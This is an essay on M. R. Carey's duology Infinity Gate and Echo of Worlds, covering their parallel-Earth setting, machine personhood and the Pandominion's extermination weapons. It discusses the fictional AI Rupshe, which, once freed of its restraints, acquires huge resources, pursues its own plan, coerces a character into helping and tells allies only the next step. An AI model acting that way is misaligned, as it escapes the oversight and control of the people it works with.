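# M. R. Carey's Echo of Worlds and the war between the Pandominion and the machines

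## The two novels, their setting and the two empires

*Infinity Gate* (2023) and *Echo of Worlds* (2024) are science fiction novels by the British writer M. R. Carey. Together they tell the story of a war between two civilisations, each spread across a great many parallel Earths. One is the Pandominion, an empire of humans and of peoples descended from other animals. The other is the Ansurrection, also called the machine hegemony, a civilisation of linked machine minds. Neither side accepts that the other consists of thinking beings. A small group of deserters, fugitives and artificial intelligences (AIs) tries to stop the war before it ruins both.

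Carey was born in Liverpool in 1959 and taught for fifteen years before becoming a full-time writer. He had long runs on the comics *Lucifer* and *Hellblazer*, according to the profile in *M.R. Carey*, an interview in the American science fiction trade magazine *Locus*. His best-known novel is *The Girl with All the Gifts* (2014), and he also wrote the script for its film adaptation.

### Publication and awards

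Carey's publisher, Orbit, planned two books from the start, as its *Acquisition announcement* shows. The first came out on 28 March 2023 and the second on 25 June 2024, a little later than the spring date Orbit had promised. Cheryl Morgan reviewed both in the online magazine Salon Futura, and the review titled *Echo of Worlds* describes them as one long novel that the publisher split in two. There are good reasons to accept this view, since the first volume stops on a cliffhanger and Carey told Locus that he needs to know the ending of a book while he is writing it. The critic Paul Di Filippo had expected a long series, but in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Echo of Worlds by M.R. Carey* (2024) he calls the work "manifestly a duology" because the second volume ends with such finality.

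A standalone novel, *Outlaw Planet*, followed in November 2025. Its place in the series is a little unclear. Hachette UK, Orbit's parent company, calls *Echo of Worlds* the "second and final novel" on its page for the book, but also lists *Outlaw Planet* there as one of three "Pandominion novels".

*Infinity Gate* was a finalist for two prizes on its own. One was the Philip K. Dick Award, for science fiction first published in paperback in the United States. Locus' *Jacobs Wins 2024 Philip K. Dick Award* (2024) names *These Burning Stars* by Bethany Jacobs as the winner. The other was the Kitschies, a British prize for speculative fiction then in its last year. Locus' *2023 (And Final) Kitschies Shortlists* (2024) includes *Infinity Gate* on the novel shortlist, and Science Fiction Awards Database's *The Kitschies 2024* lists Sandra Newman's *Julia* as the winner. Morgan had regretted that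 award rules would keep the two volumes apart, but the judges of the Sidewise Awards, for alternate history, named both books as a single finalist for 2024 under the title *The Pandominion*, according to Uchronia's *The Sidewise Awards for Alternate History*. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Sidewise Awards 2025* lists Sophie Burnham's *Sargassa* as the winner.

### Parallel Earths and Stepping

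Every world in the story is Earth, the third planet of the same sun, in a different universe. Its inhabitants call it Jaarde, Ut, Tellus, Bhumi or Dikiu. Travel between these universes is called Stepping. According to Psychopomp's *Clash of (Multiverse) Empires*, a traveller always arrives at exactly the spot on the new Earth that they left on the old one, so reaching another city on another Earth still requires ordinary travel.

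In *Echo of Worlds*, the field that carries a traveller takes 2.81 seconds to form. Most travellers use a fixed platform called a Step plate, because it makes them much less likely to materialise inside a solid object. Anyone who uses a portable plate, nicknamed a dead-drop, has to rely on the Registry, the Pandominion's central computing system, to keep the plate from activating until the far side is clear. The Registry calculates and sequences every Step in the empire, billions of them a minute.

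Pandominion signals cannot cross between universes, so a drone has to carry each message. A question and its answer take at least 5.62 seconds, twice the time of one Step. In the first book, the characters work out that they can hold a conversation across universes if a second drone shuttles back and forth to relay the speech.

The rule has two consequences for the war. First, the Pandominion has no use for starships. Its peoples lost interest in space travel once physics had put the stars out of reach, and they gave it up altogether when they discovered Stepping. Second, no enemy is ever far away, because an army on another Earth is, in effect, already standing on the same ground.

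The geography of these Earths is nearly constant, which is why so much of the story can happen in one city, Lagos, but their living things differ. In the Salon Futura article *Infinity Gate* (2023), Morgan infers that only life can make universes branch in Carey's scheme, since the continents are the same on each world while evolution has taken a different course. This may simplify the novel, in which Hadiz Tambuwal, the physicist who discovers Stepping in the opening chapters, thinks universes diverge at every subatomic event, with no special role for life. Either way, the Earths have produced many intelligent peoples: feline, canine, ursine, mustelid (the weasel family), lagomorph (rabbits and hares) and many others, as well as the descendants of apes. Within the Pandominion, a member of any of these peoples has a citizen's rights and is a *self*, the novels' word for a thinking being that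 counts as a person.

Something called the Scour has stripped some Earths of all life, and nobody in the first book knows what it is. The Unvisited is a much larger region beyond the worlds that the Registry has numbered. The empire worries about its unknown inhabitants, and according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Infinity Gate*, Hadiz's experiments attract attention because of fear of incursions from there.

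### The Pandominion

Estimates of the Pandominion's size vary. Morgan writes of thousands of universes, while Mogsy (2023), in *Book Review*, puts it at roughly a million worlds, which is also the publisher's figure. It is nominally an alliance for politics and trade, but the narrator of *Echo of Worlds* describes it as "wavering forever between performative democracy and naked tyranny".

The Omnipresent Council sits at the top of the Pandominion, alongside the high command of the army, the Cielo. The Council can requisition a member world's factories and conscript its citizens, though it had never needed a draft before the machine war. Cielo soldiers wear scarlet armour over bodies that the empire has enhanced with machinery. The army has whole planets to itself, fortress worlds called Bivouacs that hold billions of troops and millions of civilian staff. Administrators work from redoubts,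 fortified office buildings with gun turrets at the corners of the corridors.

An enormous civil service stands between the Council and ordinary citizens. Coordinator Melusa Baxemides, one of its senior officials, handles staffing and supply for three Bivouacs and uses public money to pursue private grudges. Orso Vemmet is a watchmaster, a minor post in a department called Contingencies, and has to deal with unlicensed travellers. They matter because, as Nicoll (2024) points out in *Pay The Piper*, the empire's power rests partly on its control of Stepping. Maria Haskins, in her Psychopomp review, sees in Vemmet's career a system that runs on rivalry, careerism and corruption far more than on ideology, and in which mediocre people cause terrible suffering as part of their daily work. Separatists opposed to the empire were stepping up their attacks until the war pushed all other concerns aside.

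Carey has said where this comes from. In an interview with Grimdark Magazine, which Psychopomp quotes, he discussed how his view of Britain's colonial past shaped the two books. He called *Infinity Gate* partly a story about empire, and said that he therefore wanted "a setting that gives the lie to that nostalgic imperial myth". That setting was Lagos, the largest city of a former British colony. The choice does some work in the plot too, since the person who upsets the Pandominion is a Nigerian scientist whom it has never heard of. As to whether an English novelist gets the city right, Morgan, who has never been there, leaves the question open but thinks the book reads as if its author knew Lagos. Carey thanks the novelist Tade Thompson in the acknowledgements, and Thompson has praised the result. (Morgan had worked with Carey on an earlier trilogy, so this is a friendly witness.)

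### The Ansurrection

The machines have no council or officials. The fullest description of how their side works comes from an enemy, Kavak Dromishel, a weapons researcher who asks Baxemides for money early in *Echo of Worlds*. Dromishel has good reason to make the machines sound easy to destroy, but the account explains what Pandominion soldiers have seen in battle, and Baxemides does not dispute its facts.

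In this account each machine mind is a pattern of signals running in silicates that are solid and liquid at the same time, a material the Pandominion cannot make. The machines can copy this pattern, so if a soldier destroys a combat robot, its mind continues elsewhere and can move into another body. The minds are not separate in the way animal minds are, because they constantly exchange data. Dromishel argues that since they consist of data, they are exchanging parts of themselves. Together they form a collective that keeps dividing into smaller collectives for particular tasks and then merging again. Dromishel compares it to a liquid, which takes the shape of whatever bowl one pours it into.

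The collective extends across universes. When the Pandominion first attacked a machine world, reinforcements from other Earths arrived within four seconds. The Pandominion's own drones would have needed at least 5.62 seconds to relay a call for help and a reply. Dromishel concludes that the machines can signal directly between universes with little or no delay. Cielo tacticians call a group of machine worlds that come to each other's aid like this a cascade. The Pandominion does not know how many machine worlds there are, and the narrator remarks that the machine hegemony may have been the larger of the two empires.

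The Ansurrection's origin is much less clear than its structure. Morgan and Di Filippo, who retell the story in detail, both describe a machine civilisation that existed before the Pandominion found it, and neither names a maker. In Salon Futura, Morgan has the Pandominion come upon a world that only machines inhabit, and compares the moment to Columbus's landing. According to Di Filippo, in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Infinity Gate by M. R. Carey*, the Pandominion discovers a second empire that already spans many universes. The world of that first meeting has an ordinary survey number, U3087453622, which the Cielo later shortened to A-One. Other sources suggest different origins. The publisher describes an AI threat that "arises" in its blurb for *Infinity Gate*, and the name Ansurrection sounds like "insurrection", so a reader might expect a revolt of the empire's own machines. Some plot summaries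 trace the whole civilisation to one scientist's self-improving AI. However, the one AI that a scientist is known to have built in the opening chapters is Rupshe, created by the cyberneticist Andris Bagdonas, and it is not part of the Ansurrection.

### The story of *Infinity Gate*

The narrator of both books is an unnamed artefact that became conscious during the war. It begins *Infinity Gate* by crediting its birth to Hadiz Tambuwal, Essien Nkanika and Topaz Tourmaline FiveHills, none of whom intended it.

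Hadiz is a particle physicist on an Earth much like ours, some years from now. Droughts, famines and wars over resources are destroying it. She works at Campus Cross, a research institute outside Lagos that the Catholic Church and three billionaires founded to look for a last-minute rescue. When the commute becomes too unpleasant, she moves into a storeroom in her laboratory. Her colleagues leave one by one, but she still signs a chit for every meal she takes from the empty canteen.

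She is looking for dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe and remains unexplained. She thinks its particle becomes rarer as gravity becomes stronger, so nobody will ever catch one on the surface of a planet. Because she cannot go to the space between the galaxies, she tries to imitate it inside a steel sphere the size of a coconut. She overwrites the physical properties that mark a small volume as being where it is, so that it resembles empty space far away. The air in the sphere warms by a few thousandths of a degree, which should not happen, and its molecules flow smoothly, as if in a current. When she stills their stray motion, the sphere crumples because the air inside has gone.

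Hadiz dislikes AI, but she then consults one, Rupshe. Rupshe reasons that if the air was not destroyed and could not get through the steel, it must have moved somewhere else without crossing the space between. They prepare to send a traceable substance after it. The air turns out to have gone to another Earth.

Hadiz explores and finds mostly empty worlds with clean air and water. The Registry detects each trip, and the case goes to Vemmet. When her own Earth collapses, Hadiz moves to a neighbouring one where Lagos is still inhabited, and becomes involved with Essien, a petty thief and sex worker. Essien learns her secret and plans to steal it and strand her on a deserted world, but Cielo soldiers arrive first. Hadiz appears to die, Essien ends up in the Cielo, and Baxemides banishes Vemmet to the prison world Tsakom for mishandling the case.

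Then the Pandominion meets the machines and goes to war. On Ut, a world of rabbit people, the student Topaz, or Paz, has made a close friend called Dulcimer Coronal, who proves to be an agent of the Ansurrection. The two flee together across several universes. Vemmet meanwhile escapes from Tsakom by turning his hut into a Step plate, and the hut appears on one of the Bivouacs just long enough to pick up two deserters, Essien and a corporal named Moon Sostenti. By the end of the book the survivors have found one another and stand against both empires. The group consists of:

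- Hadiz Tambuwal, who now exists only as a digital recording of her mind.
- Rupshe, an untethered AI, meaning one without built-in restraints, which is of a kind that the Pandominion forbids.
- Essien Nkanika, who has done terrible things as a soldier and wants to atone for them.
- Moon Sostenti, a foul-mouthed cat woman who enjoys killing.
- Paz, sixteen or nineteen years old depending on the reviewer, and for Haskins the moral centre of the story.
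- Dulcimer Coronal, or Dulcie, the machine spy who has turned against the Ansurrection.
- Orso Vemmet, whose distant ancestors were hedgehogs and moonrats, and who would rather not be there.

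## Who counts as a person in the novels

In the Pandominion's language, a "self" must be able to think and must know that it exists. The word does not imply being human, which suits an empire where a bear can hold a university post and a cat can be a corporal.

The narrator best explains what selfhood requires, because it has existed both without a self and with one. For centuries it was a "thing". It recalls in *Echo of Worlds* that it received commands, put them in order and acted on them without knowing what a command was. In *Infinity Gate* it dates its birth to the moment when it could suddenly reflect on its own existence. Calculating power alone, then, does not make a self. But something without a self can later become one, and the narrator compares its centuries without awareness to a child's time in the womb.

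The Pandominion applies a cruder test. It accepts organic beings of any ancestry as selves and rejects all machines, whatever they can do. When the Ansurrection attacks fifteen of the Bivouacs, the empire's leaders refuse to distinguish the enemy's soldiers from its ships, ground cars and combat vehicles, because they regard all machines as equipment. Nobody therefore knows how many troops took part. The only estimate is by weight, at two to three hundred gigatons on each world, or about a third of the mass of all living matter on an average Earth. The Pandominion counts its own people individually and puts the survivors in the low millions. The narrator first calls the reasons for this policy ideological, then admits they are "blind prejudice".

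Machine minds move between bodies, so a tank might house one as easily as a walking robot. This gives the army a practical excuse for not knowing how to count them, but the Pandominion's leaders have gone further and decided that there are no machine minds to count.

### Dromishel's case

The arguments for the rule come out when Dromishel asks Baxemides to fund his suppression wave, a weapon meant to erase the signals in which machine minds exist. Neither of them is discussing ethics, so the reader has to pick the arguments out of a sales pitch.

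Dromishel starts by defining a machine consciousness, "for the sake of argument", as a digital simulation of an organic being's intelligence. Baxemides restates this more rudely, saying that the machines have "inferior imitations of our brains". Neither gives any evidence.

The Ansurrection may have had no original to imitate. Leach's review, *Infinity Gate by M R Carey*, describes the Ansurrection's worlds as home only to machines "with no apparent biological progenitors". In a BookWyrm review, *Paul reviewed Infinity Gate by M. R. Carey (The Pandominion, #1)*, Paul goes a little further and takes the novel to suggest that machine consciousness could evolve without an organic creator. If so, Dromishel's definition does not describe the enemy. His argument would be weak even if some forgotten people had built the first machines. Although a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a simulated calculation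 still produces the right answer. Dromishel's argument works only if thought is like the storm, which his definition assumes.

He also says that a machine mind is "only electrons moving in a circuit", or in something like a circuit, and can be suppressed like any other physical process. This is probably true, but it is just as true of his own mind. A minute earlier he explained that the machines' silicates contain nodes that amplify or damp their neighbours' signals, much as neurons do in an organic brain. He made his name by using digital structures to repair damaged nerve tissue, so he knows that electronics can take over some of a living nerve's work. His current research is mostly about sabotaging organic nervous systems, so if a mind didn't count because it could be interrupted, organic minds wouldn't count either.

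Carey also shows Dromishel forgetting that his colleagues exist when he is absorbed in work. There is nothing personal in the way he uses them, because for it to be personal "he would have had to acknowledge your personhood in ...". This suggests that his failure to recognize other minds has little to do with what they are made of, though it does not refute his arguments.

His remaining arguments, that machines can be copied and that the Ansurrection has no single identity, are harder to dismiss. The machine characters are a better test of them than anything he and Baxemides say.

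### Rupshe, before and after

Bagdonas named his AI, Rupshe, after a goddess in his favourite fantasy novel who came down to Earth and sided with mortals. He tells Hadiz Tambuwal that the AI can offer ideas as well as calculations, and that it "skirts the edge of sentience". Hadiz asks if he always uses feminine pronouns for strings of code, and whether he thinks women skirt the edge of sentience too. Bagdonas blushes and, a little later, corrects himself from "her" to "it".

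The first conversation between Hadiz and Rupshe gives some idea of how a restrained AI behaves. Rupshe says it would be happy to help, but it is a bookable resource and she needs to submit form CAA-39 to her line manager. Hadiz replies that her line manager could be dead in a ditch. She goes to the deserted Biology department, logs in as a former colleague and grants herself all of Rupshe's running time. Yet this obedient system finds the hidden assumption in her reasoning about the vanished air, and when she thanks it sarcastically, it notices and apologises. She thinks it sounds slightly smug.

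Hadiz later frees Rupshe from its programmed restraints, according to Levi Hobbs (2024), a reader who reviewed the second novel at length on Goodreads. That makes it untethered. (In Salon Futura, Cheryl Morgan has Hadiz create Rupshe by accident, but in the novel the AI is already running when Hadiz first consults it.)

Rupshe is already plainly intelligent before its release, when it still asks for forms, but it serves whoever has the right password. The release lets it choose its own goals. It then acquires huge resources, forms its own view of the war and recruits a team to stop it.

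This shows that the Pandominion's reasoning is circular. Because it permits only restrained AIs, it rarely sees a machine act on its own account, and so it goes on believing that machines have no selves to express. Its ban is also slightly odd, since there seems little reason to forbid freeing a machine that cannot have a will of its own.

A defender of the ban could answer that a thing, such as a fire, can be dangerous without being a person. Rupshe's conduct gives some support to the view that it is dangerous. Di Filippo calls it friendly and protective towards humans, but also says that Orso Vemmet has been "shanghaied" into helping. Another Goodreads reviewer, Julie, finds it suspicious that Rupshe tells the team only the next step of its plan. There is a fair case for being wary of free AIs, but it differs from Dromishel's because it involves keeping secrets from allies, which is how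 a person behaves rather than a piece of equipment.

### Hadiz and the copied mind

Dromishel says that a machine mind can be "cut and pasted, like any code", so a soldier who destroys a combat robot destroys only a shell. That would seem to mean the soldier has not killed anything.

At most, this shows that machines are hard to kill. It is also a strange claim from the inventor of the suppression wave. If the weapon works as he promises, it will delete the mind itself, leaving the shells as scrap and no spare copy to download.

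The recorded Hadiz makes the argument even harder to accept. Her mind now runs in what SFFWorld's *Echo of Worlds by M. R. Carey* calls an AI construct, and one Goodreads reviewer describes her as "confined to a box". She is a digital version of an organic being's intelligence, which is almost exactly how Dromishel defines an AI. The definition fits her better than it fits the Ansurrection, because she certainly had an organic original. Under a strict reading of the Pandominion's rule, she stopped being a self when her body died, and she is a string of code by her own earlier standard.

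Di Filippo calls the digital Hadiz "an uploaded person", while Kirkus Reviews calls her "a digital copy" of a dead physicist. The second phrase suggests that the real Hadiz may be gone and that the box may hold only her likeness. Even then, the recording could be a person in its own right. One could mourn the woman who died at Lagos and still accept that the mind in the box thinks, remembers and would rather not be erased. For the Pandominion's rule, it matters only whether the recording is a person, and it could be one even if it is a copy.

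### Dulcie and the single identity

Dromishel's best argument starts from the machines' constant exchange of data. "Therefore they swap self," he tells Baxemides, and he concludes that the Ansurrection has no unitary identity or consciousness. If a self must be one continuous being with a clear boundary, nothing in the Ansurrection is a self.

He doesn't stick to this consistently. He uses the word "self" for what the machines exchange. He calls them "pseudo-minds", but a moment later he warns that his weapon may be less effective if the "collective mind realises what's happening" and isolates itself, which would require it to think. He can fairly claim only that the Ansurrection does not consist of separate, lasting individuals.

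Dulcie, the spy who befriends Paz, comes from the machine collective. Publishers Weekly describes an infiltrator "that seeks individuality" and sees the friendship as one of the main ways the first book explores machine personhood. By the second book Dulcie is firmly on Paz's side and lives in a damaged robot body, which SFFWorld says is a monkey's.

Dulcie is still a machine mind, but is now an individual with a particular friend and a loyalty that runs against the Ansurrection's interests. So the Ansurrection lives as a collective, but this does not limit what a machine mind can become. Still, we can learn rather little from a defector who has become an individual about the machines who never left, whom Dromishel proposes to kill.

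The novels call a machine self "et", because "it" would imply that nobody is there. Hobbs, who has studied some linguistics, thinks "it" would have done well enough and never got used to the new word. He explains that a language gains new nouns all the time but hardly ever a new pronoun, since pronouns belong to the small set of words that hold sentences together, and the brain handles these differently. Julie found "et" annoying too. The complaint is reasonable, but the awkwardness may be useful, because a reader who stumbles over "et" has to notice each time that the machine is a self, whereas Bagdonas could slide from "her" to "it" in the middle of a conversation.

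### How organic life looks to the machines

The machines make the same mistake about organic beings. In Morgan's summary, each side takes the other for vermin. Hobbs writes that the machines know they are alive but doubt that creatures made of flesh are, since these might be no more than advanced slime moulds. According to Julie, the machine collective does not understand that a single, separate being can be sentient, so it takes the soldiers who keep appearing on its worlds for animals and swats them.

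If Julie is right, each side wrongly assumes that a real mind must be like its own. Dromishel thinks the machines have no real minds because they are not separate individuals, while the machines think organic creatures have none because they are.

According to Kirkus Reviews, the Pandominion and the Ansurrection cannot negotiate because neither empire recognises the other as sentient. This is a better explanation than Di Filippo's claim that no communication with the Ansurrection is possible, which cannot be literally true. The two sides have the means to talk, because the Ansurrection produced an agent who could pass for a schoolgirl and keep up a friendship. The use of a spy does not prove that the machines secretly recognised their enemies as sentient, since people go to great lengths to study animals, sometimes in disguise, without thinking of them as persons.

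### Moon's objection

Moon Sostenti wants the machine intelligences eradicated or, failing that, to "get blisteringly drunk", as another Goodreads reviewer, Lata, puts it. Moon enjoys killing in general, but she also has more reason than most to hate the machines. The Ansurrection laid waste to fifteen worlds, including Bivouac 19, the one she deserted from, and she had probably served with some of the dead.

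Moon's position also holds even though Dromishel's arguments fail. She can accept that the machines think and still say that they are killing everyone she knows, that they regard her as an animal, and that nobody has found a way to make them stop. These are reasons to fight, but they don't justify exterminating a whole civilisation, including any parts of it that have never attacked anyone. Dulcie's change of sides also shows that at least one machine could be persuaded. Moon ends up working beside Dulcie, under a plan that an untethered AI devised.

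Whether Carey gives Moon's side a fair hearing is debatable. Leach thought that in the first book both sides of the argument "make a compelling case". Saif Shaikh, reviewing the second on Goodreads, complains that the characters move too quickly to the side of good and that Moon is reduced to a stock naysayer. SFFWorld still finds grey areas in the second book, with a running debate about whether machine society is as bad as the Pandominion claims. The balance seems to shift between the volumes, since the narrator calls the Pandominion's view blind prejudice in the opening pages of *Echo of Worlds*, which leaves little room for Moon's position.

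### Whether a collective can be a self

The machines that readers come to like are all individuals. Rupshe is a single AI with a name and a voice, Dulcie has left the collective, Hadiz used to be human, and the narrator says "I". A sceptic could conclude that the novels welcome machines only once they have become enough like people.

Much of the evidence suggests that machines need not leave the collective to count as persons. The narrator's charge of prejudice concerns the Ansurrection's ordinary troops, who are still part of the collective. The team wants to save "both machines and humans alike", as Di Filippo says, not just the machines that defect. Kirkus Reviews takes the moral to be that we must respect sentient beings however alien they "look, think, or behave", which surely includes beings that think together. The heroes also intend to plead with the Mother Mass, a living mind the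 size of a planet, which suggests that a strange mind can still be a person. The Mother Mass is a weaker precedent than it looks, though, because it is one mind and, unlike the collective, does not keep dividing and merging.

On balance, the novels seem to treat killing the collective as wrong, without settling whether it is one self, billions, or a number that changes from moment to moment. Selves can be counted, so the word may not suit a civilisation that Dromishel compares to an ocean. Weighing the enemy by the gigaton was prejudice, but even if the Cielo had tried in good faith to count the minds that landed on Bivouac 8, the total might have changed from one second to the next.

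## How each side comes to plan the other's extermination

The Pandominion seems to have started the fighting. It first met the machines on the world later called A-One, which was also the target of the Cielo's first attack. Kavak Dromishel, the weapons researcher in *Echo of Worlds*, recalls that the machines soon beat the soldiers back. The provocation is less clear, and may have been only the discovery of the machines. Di Filippo writes that the Pandominion discovers a second empire "and goes to war", and mentions no incident in between. Julie, on Goodreads, jokingly explains the decision by saying that everyone has seen *The Matrix*.

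### The fortress worlds and the invasion

The machines struck back at Bivouacs 8 to 22, fifteen of the army's fortress worlds, which the Pandominion had thought impregnable. These worlds held billions of soldiers, fleets of warships, many thousands of artillery divisions and millions of civilian workers. According to the narrator of *Echo of Worlds*, the machines destroyed them within hours. They used two to three hundred gigatons of force on each world, or at least 3,000 gigatons in all. The survivors numbered in the low millions. If that means at most five million, and "billions" means at least two billion, no more than one person in 400 survived.

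The loss left the Cielo much less able to respond to a sudden attack, which exposed the empire's ordinary worlds and their huge civilian populations. The Omnipresent Council and the high command did not wait to see whether the machines would attack these worlds. They enlarged their existing plans for a broad assault and Stepped hundreds of millions of reserve troops onto almost a third of the known machine worlds. To supply the invasion, the Council took over factories on more than a thousand worlds and mines on about a thousand more.

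This time the Cielo soldiers knew what to expect. They advanced slowly behind force walls, with air and orbital support, but their losses were enormous from the start and grew steadily worse. The machines fought at every scale, down to the molecular, and kept coming at the same pace however many the soldiers destroyed.

The Pandominion was already looking for something that would destroy the machines "once and for all" during the invasion, so extermination was not simply a last resort. But an ultimate weapon became more attractive because the Pandominion could not win the war on the ground.

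### The first Robust Rebuke projects

Robust Rebuke was the collective codename for the experimental weapons programmes. The Cielo had asked the empire's scientists for ideas, and thousands of research teams replied, each on a different world. Coordinator Melusa Baxemides became a liaison officer for the programmes after the Bivouacs fell. The disaster had removed much of her usual work, and she had a very high security clearance.

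The first project the Pandominion dropped was Hammer of God, which the narrator of *Echo of Worlds* says somebody stole from an ancient work of science fiction. Crews would fly to the asteroid belts of about a hundred Pandominion systems, fit engines to large asteroids and steer them towards a planet. At the last moment, when it was too late for anyone to deflect the asteroids, the Pandominion would Step them into the machines' universes. Since a Step moves an object to the same position in another universe, each asteroid would presumably have been on course for one of the Pandominion's own Earths until then, though the narrator does not list this among the objections. The main objection was how long the plan would take. The Cielo had some warships that could operate in space, but the Pandominion had long ago abandoned space travel, and reviving it for this purpose would have taken a decade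 or more.

The planners also doubted that the asteroids would do enough damage. The smallest suitable ones weighed only about a thousand tons, and one hitting at a typical asteroid speed would release about as much energy as three Hiroshima bombs. Larger ones could devastate an inhabited world, but the machines had no crops or livestock to lose, and they had a practically unlimited labour force to make repairs.

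Sunburn would have drawn a plume of energy out of the sun to scorch a machine world to the bedrock. The technology was hard to test, and the plume would have spread slowly enough that the machines could have seen it coming, Stepped away and joined the inevitable counter-attack.

Eraser was simpler. The Pandominion would Step enormous bombs straight to ground level, where nothing could intercept them, and break the planet apart. The high command loved this plan, but the machines could build and deliver the same bombs just as quickly, so the planners dropped the project for fear of giving them the idea.

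### Strange Attractor

The Pandominion used only one weapon from the first round, a computer virus called Strange Attractor that was developed on a world called Dhu. It looked like an equation, and machine minds found it irresistible. Each attempt to solve it changed the equation's original values, so the problem kept branching and took up more of the machine's processing power until none was left for anything else. Before it failed completely, the machine would ask those around it for help with the calculation, which spread the virus to them.

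The virus did extremely well in laboratory tests. The researchers also tried it on combat units that the Cielo had captured from the Ansurrection, and it quickly made them inert. If the machines are selves, as the narrator believes, the researchers killed prisoners of war in these experiments.

The Cielo's plan to destroy the machines with a virus cleverly exploited their habit of helping one another. It chose a hundred worlds, each in a different cascade of mutually supporting machine worlds. A few minutes after infecting them, it meant to launch an ordinary assault. Many of the machines' reinforcements would then come from infected worlds and bring the virus with them.

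In *Echo of Worlds*, the machines notice the virus too soon for it to escape from any of the sites. Those that can Step disappear and cut off all contact. Others raise an alarm, and the uninfected machines nearby withdraw. Floating gun platforms then arrive and melt down the infected ones, usually less than ten minutes after the first infection.

Baxemides then had to review the ideas that the programme had already rejected. She wanted a weapon that would be ready in months, strike quickly and work evenly over great distances. These requirements were all practical, as were the objections to the earlier projects. No one in the review asks whether it would be wrong to destroy a civilisation, or whether some machine worlds might have had nothing to do with the war. This is consistent with the Pandominion's belief that machines are equipment and so cannot be wronged.

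### Dromishel's four seconds

Dromishel begins his pitch to Baxemides with the first battle on A-One, where machine reinforcements arrived within four seconds. With the Pandominion's methods, calling for help and sending it would have required two Steps, which take at least 5.62 seconds, even if nobody spent time reading the message or deciding what to send.

If the reinforcements needed the usual 2.81 seconds to Step in, only 1.19 seconds remained for the call to reach them and for them to start moving. A drone could not have delivered the call that quickly, so Dromishel concludes that the machines can signal directly between universes.

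The argument has a gap, because it assumes that the machines need as long to Step as the Pandominion does. If they could Step in under two seconds, a drone could have fetched help within four. This is plausible, since Di Filippo describes the Ansurrection's technology as superior. Dromishel calls his conclusion "almost incontestable", which is too strong, although he adds that the machines have had the same advantage in every battle since. Baxemides does not question the conclusion.

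His weapon could still work if he were wrong about this. He promises to destroy the machines on one planet at a time, which requires only that they communicate constantly within each planet, as the Cielo had seen them do. But he never explains why, if he is right, a failure that spreads through the machines' connections would stop at the edge of one universe.

### How the suppression wave would work

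The Pandominion already uses force lattices to strengthen physical structures. Dromishel believes he can adapt them to act on matter at the subatomic level and suppress the signals in the machines' silicates. A machine mind consists of those signals, so suppressing them would destroy it.

Because the machines are always exchanging parts of themselves, a failure in one place would spread to its neighbours, then to theirs, and grow as it went. Dromishel compares this to pouring poison into water and letting the tides carry it. A single device might kill every machine on a planet, or at least on a continent.

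Strange Attractor had relied on the same connections, and the machines had defeated it by breaking them. Baxemides asks what happens if they isolate themselves again. Dromishel replies that they would lose the flow of information that lets them react so fast, so the enemy would be either dead or blind. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because the virus had already made machines on a hundred worlds cut themselves off, and they had contained it within minutes. To do better, the wave would have to travel faster than their warnings, or the Cielo would have to attack while they were still blind. Dromishel gives no figure for the wave's speed.

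He also doesn't mention any danger to his own side. According to Di Filippo, the weapon "might also kill every human alive". A likely reason is that brains also run on electrical signals. The machines' silicates, whose nodes work much as neurons do, operate at 700 to 900 millivolts, while the pulse in a human nerve cell is only about 100. A field that could stop the machines' signals might well stop the brain's too. The Pandominion also depends on machinery, from the implants in its soldiers to the Registry.

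### Whether the weapon causes the Scour

The Scour, the catastrophe that has stripped some Earths of all life, is older than the suppression wave, so Dromishel's device cannot have caused those deaths. Dead worlds already appear in *Infinity Gate*, and Mark Yon of SFFWorld describes the Scour as a mysterious occurrence in the past.

Rupshe's theory, as Julie explains it, is that the dead worlds are the remains of earlier wars in which two mighty empires collided. If Rupshe is right, the war between the Pandominion and the machines will end the same way. The publisher's synopsis of the second novel refers to thousands of planets falling. Saif Shaikh, also on Goodreads, therefore treats the Scour as a case of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War term for a nuclear exchange that neither side could survive.

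The evidence here does not identify the weapon that would cause a Scour, but the suppression wave is an obvious candidate. The narrator of *Echo of Worlds* says that Dromishel used it "with such disastrous consequences", and that Baxemides' efforts were central to the end of her civilisation. According to the synopsis, the builders of the Pandominion's doomsday machines do not know how to control them.

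But Julie notes that not even microbes survive on a Scour world. Microbes have no nerves, so a weapon that only silenced brains and computers would leave them alive. The wave might still kill them if it suppressed all electrical activity, since bacteria depend on a small voltage across their cell membranes, but it would then be much more powerful than the weapon Dromishel describes. It is safer to say that, in Rupshe's theory, the war leads to the next Scour and the wave may be the means.

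### How the project gets approved

The war made it dangerous to be seen combining machines with living tissue, so Dromishel gave up repairing nerves and turned to sabotaging them. He hopes the suppression wave will make him at least head of his department, and probably vice chancellor of his university. Either post would give him power over colleagues who he feels have never respected him enough.

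He also hides the fact that the wave was not his idea. He found it in notes that an ancestor, one of the designers of the Registry, had written in the margins of her work, which is why he can promise a full design in three weeks and a working prototype in a month. The narrator suspects this is also why he understands the device so poorly. He avoids talking about his ancestor in case anyone compares her work with his, though the comparison might have shown what he had missed.

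Baxemides comes close to finding out. As he is leaving, she asks why his name is familiar, and he has to tell her about the Registry. "A proud heritage," she replies, and hands him over to her clerks. During the interview she asked whether the weapon would work, how far it would reach, what would happen if the machines isolated themselves, and how soon he could show results, but not what else it might kill.

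She calls his timetable implausible, but when he repeats it, she gives him funds for a team of a thousand, though he had spoken of a hundred. She also assigns him a liaison from the Council, who must countersign his requests for staff, materials and buildings. She presents this as a way to get the requests approved immediately, though it also looks like a safeguard.

For part of the meeting, Baxemides checks reports of the hunt for Orso Vemmet and the two deserters while Dromishel talks. She has probably spent more on the hunt than she can justify. After the meeting, she congratulates herself on her excellent work and opens the next file.

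Anna, another reviewer on Goodreads, thinks these chapters show how procedure and a disregard for collateral damage can lead to genocide. That seems right, since nobody at the meeting has to feel hatred, and the project moves forward because everyone gets something out of it. Maria Haskins's view in Psychopomp is that careerism drives the Pandominion more than ideology does. This fits Dromishel well but Baxemides less so, since the narrator calls her "a true zealot". Her faith in the empire mostly makes her careless, because she can hardly imagine it failing.

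Di Filippo compares Baxemides to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, but with a bigger ego. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider bomb project for the US Army, might be a closer match, because Baxemides does no research and has to work long hours to understand enough science to tell the projects apart.

### Whether the machines are equally guilty

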